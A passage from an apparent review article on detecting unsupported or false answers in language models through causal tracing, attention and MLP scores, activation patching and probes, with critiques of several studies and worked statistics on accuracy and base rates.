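Dassen and colleagues disagree that heavy use of memory is the problem, at least for citations. They studied reports in which every sentence ends with the number of a source document, and examined the model's internal states at that number. They counted a citation as wrong if the document doesn't support the sentence, even if the sentence is true. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the citations, and its labels matched those of human assessors fairly well on a sample of 100.

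They use four scores. The first resembles the context score in ReDeEP but covers all document tokens, weighted by attention. The second is the share of attention that goes to the first input token, which they believe helps the model combine information. The third is the length of the vector that an MLP adds to the hidden state, and the fourth measures whether this vector points in the same direction as the one attention adds.

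Dassen and colleagues found that correct citations had longer MLP vectors than incorrect ones in both models they tested. They interpret this as the model's stored knowledge confirming the text it was given. The two papers measured different things, although their findings appear to contradict each other.

| | Sun and colleagues | Dassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they measured | Every token of the answer | The number in a citation |
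| What counts as an error | Content that the documents don't support | A citation to a document that doesn't support the sentence |
| Measure of MLP activity | Change in decoded word probabilities | Length of the vector added |
| Result | Higher for unsupported answers, in later layers | Higher for correct citations |
| Interventions on MLPs | Amplification, weakening and removal | None |

Both results could be right. An MLP that supplies "100 mg" from memory may override a document that gives 10 mg, while MLPs at the citation number may help match the sentence to its source. A vector's length also doesn't show what it contains, so calling it memory is an assumption in either case.

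Document length might also matter. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used a similar measure of MLP output in seven models. They trained on documents cut to 1,200 characters. On a benchmark with documents of about 3,000 characters, the relation between MLP output and unsupported text reversed in all seven models. They suggest that a longer document makes the model rely more on reading. Dassen and colleagues used long prompts, with up to 15 documents, which fits this explanation, although the benchmarks differ in more than length.

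The evidence that model size changes how MLP and attention vectors align is weaker than Dassen and colleagues imply. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors were more aligned for correct citations. In the 8B model they were less aligned, which the researchers describe as a shift from agreement to specialisation as models grow. But this reversal appeared only with the features chosen for one of three classifiers, and the other two showed the same direction as the 3B model. The comparison also covers only two models, which is too few to establish a trend, and it uses all components of the 3B model but only the top 25% in the 8B model, so size is not the only difference between them.

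When used as a detector, the four scores reached an AUROC of 0.715 for the 3B model and 0.737 for the 8B model. With the same kind of classifier, the scores from ReDeEP reached 0.668 and 0.536. The paper's claim of a 37.5% improvement comes from the 8B comparison, but another classifier raised ReDeEP's AUROC there to 0.613, and perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, reached 0.670. The 3B model produced only 93 wrong citations and the 8B model only 107, so all of these figures are uncertain.

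Unlike Sun and colleagues, Dassen and colleagues report no interventions. Their scores correlate with correct citations, but calling strong MLP activity "constructive" implies that it helps produce those citations, which correlation alone doesn't show. A direct test would be to weaken the MLPs at a correct citation and measure whether the correct citation number becomes less probable.

### Scores from a model that did not write the answer

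Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed the two ReDeEP scores in Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They asked it questions about the financial reports of large American companies and used an automatic detector to mark unsupported passages in its answers. They kept the 1,852 answers for which at least one of two larger language models gave the same verdict as the detector.

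Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so every sentence gets 448 context scores and 28 memory scores. The researchers removed redundant scores and trained four kinds of classifier on the remaining 341. The best was a support vector classifier, which separates two groups with the widest margin it can. They counted an answer as unsupported if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

They then applied the same classifier to answers written by GPT-4.1 mini, still computing the scores in Qwen. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsupported answers that the classifier flags.

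| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's scores | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked whether the answer is supported | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1, asked the same | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5, asked the same | 84.4% | 76.9% |

The scores worked as well on GPT-4.1 mini's answers as on Qwen's own. Nothing inside Qwen could have caused GPT-4.1 mini's answers, so the scores probably don't measure what caused an answer. Tan and colleagues justify the approach by assuming that any model's signals can show whether an answer relies on the retrieved documents.

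A simpler explanation is that the scores measure how well the answer fits the text. Tan and colleagues use the chunk version of the context score, in which each attention head only selects a passage from the document. A separate text-comparison model then calculates how similar that passage is to the sentence being checked. High similarity suggests that the document supports the sentence, whoever wrote it.

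Singh and colleagues argue that hallucination depends on how well an answer matches its source, and that any open model can therefore serve as the reader. Using readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, they collected eighteen kinds of signal, including attention to the document, MLP output and word overlap, as well as the result from an existing hallucination checker. Each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, so size made little difference. Signals based on attention to the document were the most useful.

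They compare these results with ReDeEP's score of 0.733, but that score is only for answers by Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP scored 0.818 on answers by the 13B model. Their claim that the method works equally well for six answering models is also unproven, because the processed dataset didn't record which model wrote each answer, so they created the six groups artificially.

Like any test of support, a reader therefore cannot tell how a model produced its answer. The reader must give "Seattle" the same score whether the model copied it from a guidebook page or recalled it, because the text is identical.

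This also applies to CORTEX and to any classifier on a reader's states. These methods can detect unsupported text but can't show whether an answer is grounded. That is enough for many users. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to stay within approved documents may not care how the model arrived at a supported sentence. But a weak signal in the reader doesn't show whether the causal path was weak in the model that wrote the answer, even if the score is called something like "parametric knowledge".

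These detectors judge the fit between two texts, so it makes sense to compare them with checkers that do the same without examining internal states. On a benchmark excluded from training, the readers used by Singh and colleagues reached 67% to 70% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck-FT5, a model trained to check claims against documents, reached 75%. The researchers attribute the gap to their shortened training documents and expect retraining to close most of it.

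## True answers with weak causal paths, and false answers with strong ones

Tracing the model that wrote an answer can reveal what caused it, which a second model reading the finished answer cannot do. But the strength of the measured path does not reliably indicate whether the answer is true. A model can recall a fact correctly while the effect at the measured site is weak, and it can reach a false answer through a strong path.

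### Another token carries the fact

When Meng and colleagues looked at individual facts instead of averages, they found that the last subject token is not always the most important one. GPT-2 XL places Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters in Tokyo. Restoring the state at "Electric" does little to bring "Tokyo" back, but restoring the state at "Mitsubishi" has a strong effect. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame". Both facts are among the 1,000 that the model completed correctly, and for one of them the effect at the last subject token was negative. A detector that measured only the last subject token would have flagged both answers as unsupported.

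The position of the decisive token can change even when the relation and the answer stay the same. Microsoft developed both NTFS, a file system, and Windows Media Player. When GPT-2 XL names the developer of NTFS, the decisive token is the last letter of "NTFS". In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media".

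A researcher can find such cases by tracing every token in the name. But a strong effect at an earlier token doesn't establish recall either. "Madame" is a French title, so it makes a French place of death more likely for anyone who holds it. To test this, the researcher could keep "Madame de" and replace "Montesson" with an invented surname. If the model still predicts the same place, the title was enough to produce it. The answer about Madame de Montesson would be true, but the model may not have recalled anything about her.

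### No token in the name stands out

The appendix includes another correctly completed fact for which the last subject token has only a weak effect and no other token in the name dominates. Meng and colleagues present it as representative of cases that don't fit the usual pattern, but don't report how common such cases are.

Meng and colleagues also describe a trace in which GPT-2 XL predicts, with low confidence, that somebody plays the piano. No group of MLP outputs inside the name is decisive, and the model seems to depend mainly on the word "performing". They do not say whether the person plays the piano, so the example shows a weak path behind a low-confidence answer that may or may not be true.

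The paper's explanation for the piano guess is plausible, but the trace alone can't confirm it. The trace adds noise only to the name, so restoring the state at "performing" can have an effect only if that word comes after the name. The clean state could help because it contains the meaning of "performing", or because attention has already copied information from the name, such as a hint that it belongs to a musician. Replacing the name with "He" would help separate these explanations. If "piano" remains a top prediction, the rest of the sentence is enough to prompt it.

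Correct answers differ in how much they depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens for 3,506 correct answers from LLaMA-3-8B and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They used the average shift as a cut-off for sorting wrong answers. Some correct answers must fall below that average, so a detector with the same cut-off would flag them too.

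### Several routes lead to the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to get from a name to a particular answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The search works as follows:

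1. Find the layer after which the model can stop processing the name. The researchers copy the name's state after one layer into all higher layers at the same position, which they call locking. The lowest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end point. In their illustration, this is layer 9.
2. Run the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the states at his name.
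3. Feed Merkel's name, in its form before the first layer, directly into a higher layer, and put Gates's states in the layers in between. If the model still answers "German", it can do without Merkel's states in those layers. The researchers take the longest jump that works. In the illustration, a jump to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 works.
4. Jump again from the layer just reached, and repeat until locking the latest state is enough to produce the answer. The layers where the jumps landed form the main route.
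5. To look for an alternative route, repeat the search without requiring it to finish by the end point from step 1.

The last step found a different route for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives averages, and route lengths include the starting embedding.

| | Llama, main route | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main route | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the route | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
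| Layer where it ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Answer lost when only the final state is kept | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

Alternative routes to an answer matter most when a researcher tests a component by breaking it, because the model may still answer by another route, just as an OR gate stays on when only one of its inputs is on. If the answer disappears only when the researcher breaks both routes, redundancy explains why breaking either one alone had little effect.

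In the restoration test in the table's last row, Hochman and colleagues put the route's final state into all the later layers and left Gates's states in the earlier ones. The model then lost the correct answer for about half of the main routes. Also inserting copies of the final state at the layers along the route reduced the failures only to 34.5% in Llama and 53.2% in Qwen. The final state contains the result of the whole route, but other positions may also need to read the name's earlier states through attention. Restoring only the final state could therefore show a weak effect for a well-stored fact. However, the test counts only whether the correct answer comes first, so that answer's probability may still have partly recovered in the failed cases.

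Hochman and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the model uses the deeper routes in an ordinary run. These routes may be leftovers from training that work only when a researcher forces the model through them. This is a serious possibility because the search feeds an unprocessed name into a deep layer, which never happens in normal use. The search also counts a route as different even if it shares some layers with the main route. But it always takes the longest available jump and can miss other routes, so it may underestimate redundancy.

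The depth of the alternative routes depends partly on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the last state on the route instead of Gates's states, the routes had nearly the same length, but the alternatives ended at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information about Gates makes the model work out the answer earlier.

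### Other layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that layers can change their behaviour when a researcher disables another layer. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, using CounterFact prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. A layer's direct contribution is how much its output at the last position, converted into logits, adds to the model's top answer. Its ablation effect is how much that answer's final logit changes when they replace the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

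Disabling a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it, so one would expect the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct contribution. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. The later layers were making up for part of the loss. If the replacement contributes nothing to the answer, and the final normalisation stays fixed, the change in the logit is

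$$\Delta z = -d_k + \sum_{l>k}(d'_l - d_l)$$

Here $d_k$ is the direct contribution of the disabled layer $k$, and $d_l$ and $d'_l$ are the contributions of a later layer before and after the intervention. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, disabling one attention layer, such as layer 18, made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later MLPs usually lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was disabled.

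Suppose the disabled layer had added 3 to the logit. Another attention layer now adds 1.5 more than before, and the MLPs subtract 1 less. The logit falls by only 0.5, so a layer that supplied most of the evidence for the answer appears to have had little effect. A researcher can detect this compensation by recording each later layer's contribution before and after the intervention, or by holding those contributions at their clean values.

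McGrath and colleagues trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain why the model learned to compensate. They also note that the compensation is incomplete on average, so it usually shrinks an effect without removing it.

### Text and memory agree

According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), tests that remove one cause at a time systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. Philosophers call it overdetermination when an effect has several such causes. This is unusual in everyday life, but neural networks have so much redundancy that researchers can often delete parts of them with little loss in performance.

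An accurate document can create the same problem, because the model may get the answer from both the document and memory. In this invented example, a guidebook page and the model's memory both support "Seattle". The log-odds of "Seattle" against all other possible next words are −2 with neither source, and the page adds 6 and memory adds 5.

| Sources available | Log-odds of "Seattle" | Probability of "Seattle" |
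|---|---|---|
| Page and memory | 9 | 99.99% |
| Memory only | 3 | 95.3% |
| Page only | 4 | 98.2% |
| Neither | −2 | 11.9% |

Removing the page reduces the probability by 4.7 percentage points, and removing memory reduces it by 1.8. Both paths look weak, even though the model has two good sources for its answer. Removing both reduces the probability by 88.1 points, which shows that the answer depends on having at least one of them. If a researcher instead started with neither source, restoring the page alone would raise the probability by 86.3 points, and restoring memory alone would raise it by 83.3.

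Measuring log-odds also helps here, since removing the page lowers them by 6 and removing memory lowers them by 5. But this works only because the example assumes that the two contributions add up. One source may instead suppress the other, a possibility *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also considers. Suppose the page prevents memory from contributing anything, and the log-odds are 4 with both sources present. If the researcher removes the page, memory becomes active and the log-odds fall only to 3. The measured effect is 1, although the page had supplied all 6 points of the increase over having neither source. Removing both sources is therefore a safer check than changing the scale.

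Another check would be to edit the page to name Portland. With the original additive numbers, the model would give "Portland" a probability of about 72% and "Seattle" about 27%. This would show that the page can outweigh memory, but not how much the page contributed to "Seattle" before the edit, because the two sources agreed then.

### The prompt gives the answer away

The total effect can also be small for a fact that the model recalls reliably. The prompt that Saynova and colleagues flagged, "professionally plays the sport of ice", makes "hockey" predictable whether or not the model can recall the player's sport.

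Suppose a model has memorised that Wayne Gretzky played ice hockey, but the prompt lets it predict "hockey" without using that fact. It might give "hockey" a probability of 97% in the clean run and 94% in the corrupted run (these numbers are invented). The total effect is only three percentage points, so a patch that merely undoes the damage cannot raise the probability by more than that.

The check is to remove the clue by rewording the prompt, for example to "The sport that Wayne Gretzky played professionally was", and trace the fact again. If the total effect is now large and the subject has a strong effect, the original result came from the wording. If the model no longer produces the answer, it probably needed the clue.

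Common answers can cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. In the sentence about Bill Gates, a model may still predict "English" when noise hides his name, because so many people in its training data speak English. If noise hid Angela Merkel's name in her sentence, "German" would probably lose a larger share of its probability. The trace for Gates could then be weaker even if the model has stored both facts equally well. Running the same sentence with several other names shows how much probability the model gives the answer without the original subject.

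### The text doesn't contain the fact

A model may also add a true fact that is missing from its source document. For example, a page might describe the Space Needle's height and restaurant but not its location, and the model might add "Seattle" from memory. Removing the page hardly changes the probability of "Seattle", so the path from the page is weak. The answer is also ungrounded and unsupported, so the source-path hypothesis holds in this case. But the answer is still true, so a weak path from the page doesn't show that an answer is false.

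Catching this mistake takes two checks that a causal trace can't replace. One compares the answer with the page, which doesn't support it, and the other compares it with an atlas, which shows that it is true.

A page can also strongly affect an answer that it doesn't support. If the page mentions ferries, coffee and a view of Mount Rainier, those details may make "Seattle" much more likely, even though they don't entail that the tower stands there. Removing the page would then have a large effect because it helped the model recall the city, but a reader still couldn't verify the answer from the page.

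### The model writes down related facts first

Something similar can happen when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning users can switch on and off, using factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most of the questions needed only a single fact, but reasoning increased the share that a model could answer correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts.

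Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

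The same comparison across both collections showed that the recalled facts helped more than meaningless text, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Meaningless text also helped. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model seems to have used the extra positions for computation.

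Gekhman and colleagues did not trace internal states, but their results suggest how a trace could mislead. Suppose a researcher keeps the list of kings and corrupts "Nepal" in the original question. The model may still answer "Birendra" because the list contains enough information to identify the country and the next king. The path from the question's subject would then be weak, even though the path from the written reasoning would be strong. When meaningless text takes the place of the list, the relevant computation may happen at the positions of the filler words, where a researcher would have little reason to look.

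To check for this, the researcher can corrupt the facts in the reasoning as well as the question. The researcher can also corrupt the question and let the model write new reasoning. This tests the whole process, but the new reasoning may reach the same answer through different steps.

The facts in the reasoning can also be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

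Harder questions could produce both more false reasoning and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false reasoning against the rate with true reasoning and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on one collection and 0.86 on the other. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because some rates came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the true-reasoning rates also flattens the fitted line.

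### Strong associations with false answers

False answers can depend on the subject as strongly as correct ones. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B gave 8,787 wrong answers. For 1,406 of these (16%), blocking attention from the subject changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. The researchers call these answers associated hallucinations.

A strong causal path therefore did not guarantee a true answer. At least one of the 3,506 correct answers must have had a path no stronger than their average. Even if all the others were above that average, more than 28% of the answers above it were wrong. This percentage would be lower on easier questions, because the model answered only 29% of the questions in this test correctly.

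The researchers used attention from the subject to define the groups, so a strong attention effect in the associated group was inevitable. They therefore also corrupted the states at the subject and at the last token. Both corruptions had large effects on correct answers and on associated hallucinations, but smaller effects on the other false answers. This makes it less likely that the similarity between correct answers and associated hallucinations comes only from how the researchers chose the groups.

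Associated hallucinations made up 14% of answers about subjects with the most Wikipedia traffic, compared with 1% for those with the least. Correct answers also increased with popularity, from 5% to 52%, so a subject's popularity doesn't help much in separating the two. Existing detectors also separated them poorly. In LLaMA-3-8B, their AUROC for distinguishing associated hallucinations from correct answers was between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. For distinguishing other false answers from correct ones, it was between 0.86 and 0.93.

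Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for associations of this kind in the words of the prompt. In one example, a prompt describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, and then continues with "He is El". The model completes the name as "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. The researchers suggest that words like "Lion", "King" and "El" together outweigh the birthplace. They measure the association between a set of input words $\tilde{s}$ and an output $\tilde{o}$ as

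$$\Psi(\tilde{o},\tilde{s}) = \log\frac{\mathbb{P}(\tilde{o}\mid\tilde{s})}{\mathbb{P}(\tilde{o})}$$

An association between a set of words and an output is positive if the output becomes more likely when the input contains those words in the same order, even if they aren't next to each other. In a simplified version of the theory, the model gives a false answer when the strongest association with that answer exceeds the strongest association with the right one. If the false association is much stronger, the model gives the false answer confidently. If both are near zero, as for a very rare fact, random sampling may decide the answer. Only an error from random sampling resembles the guess that a weak path is supposed to indicate.

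Nobody can calculate $\Psi$ over all possible prompts, so Sun, Gai and colleagues created 512 variations of each prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They then searched for the set of original tokens most strongly associated with the false answer, adding one token at a time and keeping the 20 best sets at each step.

To test a set, they kept its tokens and replaced the rest of the prompt in four ways, ranging from random tokens to new sentences written by a language model. They measured how often the same false answer returned. With sets containing half the original tokens, the false answer returned in 46.5% of tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best competing method. On Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

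In one case, the researchers gave GPT-4o the web address of a scientific paper and asked for a summary. GPT-4o instead described a different paper, a famous one on Adam, a method for training neural networks. It still named the Adam paper when the researchers kept only fragments of the address and surrounded them with random tokens.

This is good evidence that a few words can repeatedly trigger the same error, but the score counts how often the false answer returns without subtracting how often the model would give it anyway. Some of the test questions involved numbers or yes-or-no answers, where the same error can return by chance. That could explain some of the high scores, but it would also raise the competing methods' scores, so it doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

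Olmo's training data are public, so the researchers could also check where the associations came from. For each trigger and false answer, they counted how often the answer appeared in training documents that contained the trigger. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. In the version presented at NeurIPS, Sun, Gai and colleagues conclude that errors arise when frequent but non-factual associations outweigh faithful ones.

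Their method traces words in the input, not internal states, so it can't show whether these errors pass through the MLPs that Meng and colleagues identified. But it does show that a false answer can have a strong, reproducible cause.

### Corrupting a right answer and correcting a false one

A patching experiment in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) suggests that false answers may be harder to change than correct ones. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 61 prompts, with 20 random samples for each prompt. For 27 prompts, at least two samples were correct and at least two were false. For example, the model sometimes completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with "Naypyidaw", but more often wrote "Yangon".

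Comparing samples from the same prompt avoids differences in wording. Akarlar took a correct run and a false run, let both produce their first token, and replaced the last token's state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. The model then continued generating text. Each test at a given layer used eight prompts, with three trials each.

| Intervention after the first token | Best layer | Success at that layer | Average over all 28 layers |
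|---|---|---|---|
| Put a state from a false run into a correct run | 20 | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Put a state from a correct run into a false run | 24 | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Akarlar interprets the difference as a sign that false answers are stable states, which the model enters easily but has difficulty leaving. Replacing the state at layer 20 for four consecutive steps corrected 33.3% of false runs, compared with 12.5% for a single step. If this interpretation is right, restoring a correct state may have little effect even when the model can produce the correct answer. The model wrote the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", in 3 of its 20 original samples.

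The evidence for the asymmetry is weak, however, because Akarlar ran controls only for correction. Inserting a correct state from another prompt fixed 12.5% of false runs, as did inserting a state from another false run. Sampling again gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. Without similar controls for corruption, we don't know how often an irrelevant change would have turned a correct run false.

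In the original samples from the 27 prompts, about 55% of the answers were already false and 32% were correct. The 10.4% rate suggests that the model failed even more often on the eight prompts chosen for patching. A random disturbance could therefore produce false answers much more often than correct ones, even if the false state is not especially stable.

The results also vary considerably between repetitions. Akarlar reports a corruption rate of 87.5% at layer 20 in one experiment and 58.3% for the same layer and step in another. Some variation is expected with only 24 trials per test, and choosing the best of 28 layers inflates the highest figures. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and recommends a follow-up with at least 100 trials per test and layers chosen in advance. The follow-up would also need to insert unrelated states into correct runs, to find out how many turn false when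 the patch doesn't come from a false answer.

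## Measuring how well causal effects detect unsupported answers

A small causal effect is at best an imperfect warning sign, because false answers can have strong causal paths and true answers can have weak ones. To measure its accuracy, a researcher labels a set of answers, flags those with small effects, and counts the mistakes. The result depends heavily on what the labels mean, which other detectors are compared, and how common bad answers are in the test set.

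### Choosing the label

A researcher has to decide in advance whether a detector should find answers that are false, unsupported by the supplied text, or not recalled. In an invented example, a retrieval system gives 1,000 answers, and the detector flags 90% of the unsupported ones and 5% of the supported ones.

| Kind of answer | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 840 | 42 |
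| True but unsupported | 60 | 54 |
| False but supported | 40 | 2 |
| False and unsupported | 60 | 54 |

Of the 152 flagged answers, 108 (71%) are unsupported but only 56 (37%) are false, because 54 are true but unsupported. A researcher should therefore treat true but unsupported answers as a separate class and report how many of them the detector flags. The detector flags 90% of the unsupported answers but only 56% of the false ones, because it misses nearly all the false answers that the text supports.

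*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning errors, uses "unknown" as a third label for answers that don't fit a yes-or-no label. If an answer has to come from a given document, missing support is enough to label it unsupported, but in an open search, failing to find a source doesn't show that a claim is false.

"Not recalled" is the hardest label to assign. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) describes a rule that marks a question as unknown to the model if several sampled answers are all wrong. Linear probes on hidden states predicted this label accurately. But the rule would mark Obama's birthplace as unknown to a model that always answers "Chicago", even though that answer draws on a strong stored association. The PRISM tests are closer to what is needed to test the memory-path hypothesis.

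Automatic labelling adds errors. The commonly used ROUGE metric measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so it can label a correct answer false because of its wording. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) scored the same detectors against labels from ROUGE and labels from a language model to see how much the results depended on the labels. They also found that answer length correlates with the label in HaluEval, a popular benchmark, so a detector could do well there partly by measuring length.

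### Cheap baselines on the same answers

A trace needs many extra runs, so it has to beat methods that need few or none. Three are standard.

The cheapest is the probability that the model gave its own answer. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, a researcher can average the log-probabilities so that long answers don't look worse just for being long:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \mathbb{P}[y_t]$$

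Another is agreement across samples. The researcher asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the semantic entropy, $-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten answers of "Seattle" give an entropy of 0, while five of "Seattle" and five of "Portland" give 0.69.

The third is a linear probe on the hidden states. It requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, but only one ordinary run per answer.

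In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared probes with confidence on 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Model | Share of answers correct | Linear probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
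| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence outscored the probe in every model with at least 410 million parameters, even though the probe's score is the best of five token positions. For the two biggest models, the paper elsewhere gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087, which are larger than those in its table. The probe has the practical advantage that it can raise a warning before the model produces any words. Roy and colleagues also shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction at six strengths, but this corrected no wrong answers in any model. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the shift may have been too crude.

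Monea and colleagues compared their 92.8% detector only with a classifier that used the clean and corrupted probabilities. They tested neither a probe nor agreement across samples, so their results don't show whether the restored runs justify the extra computation. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared patching-based scores with probes or sampling on the same answers, though one may exist.

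*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a critic trained to classify a model's tool calls as grounded or ungrounded from the model's hidden states. The study used patching to test what the critic relies on, inserting the last-token state from an ungrounded run into a grounded one. The critic then classified the run as ungrounded in 96% of cases, although the surrounding text was still grounded. This is good evidence that the critic relies on that state and not the text, but it doesn't show how well a patching effect would work as a detector.

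Testing the detectors on the same answers also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a tracing detector classifies 92.8% of 800 answers correctly and a probe classifies 90.3% correctly. Their separate 95% intervals overlap. But if only the tracing detector is right on 40 answers and only the probe is right on 20, the difference is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

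### Holding out relations, subjects and models

The split between training and test data should put all the answers about a subject in the same set, which Monea and colleagues don't report doing. It should also hold out whole relations for testing, because a classifier may otherwise learn to recognise the type of question, for example that questions about manufacturers usually get ungrounded answers and questions about capitals don't.

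Related answers also make the test set smaller than it looks. If $m$ answers share each fact and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With two answers per fact and a correlation of 0.5, 800 answers are worth about 533.

Holding out a model is a harder test. A classifier trained on GPT-2 XL would learn to associate recall with large MLP effects at the last subject token, but Choe and colleagues found that the strongest effects in Qwen models were in early attention. A detector that needs new training data for every model may still be useful, but that requirement is worth reporting.

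*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends testing patching results on held-out families of prompts and running control patches with unrelated states. Researchers can test a detector with the same control. If effects measured at irrelevant positions classify the answers just as well, the detector's success depends little on the path the researchers meant to measure.

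### What 92.8% accuracy means in use

Sampling error is the smaller problem. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent answers, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.928 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.928 \times 0.072}{800}} = 0.928 \pm 0.018$$

So the accuracy is probably between 91.0% and 94.6%, as long as new answers resemble the tested ones.

The mix of answers matters much more. Half of the test answers were ungrounded, which is unlikely to be the rate in a working system. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are ungrounded, and the detector is right 92.8% of the time on both kinds, then the share of its flags that are right is

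$$\frac{0.928\,\pi}{0.928\,\pi + 0.072\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 answers.

| Ungrounded answers | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 464 | 36 | 93% |
| 200 (20%) | 186 | 58 | 76% |
| 50 (5%) | 46 | 68 | 40% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 71 | 12% |

When 5% of answers are unsupported, most flags are wrong. A detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 95% at that rate, which is higher than 92.8%, but it would find no unsupported answers. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare errors.

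The 40% figure is uncertain. Sampling error in the accuracy gives a range of 35% to 48%. The assumption of equal error rates matters even more, because Monea and colleagues don't report the two rates separately. The share of flags that are right could range from 27%, if all of the roughly 58 errors were false alarms among 400 grounded answers, to 100%, if all of them were missed ungrounded answers.

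A threshold chosen on balanced data is too low for rare errors. Suppose a classifier gives an answer a probability $s$ of being ungrounded, and these probabilities are accurate on balanced data. Where the true share is $\pi$, the odds become

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When 5% of answers are ungrounded, the second factor is 1/19. An answer that scores 50% then has a 5% chance of being ungrounded, and one that scores 90% has a 32% chance. An answer has to score 95% to have a 50% chance of being ungrounded.

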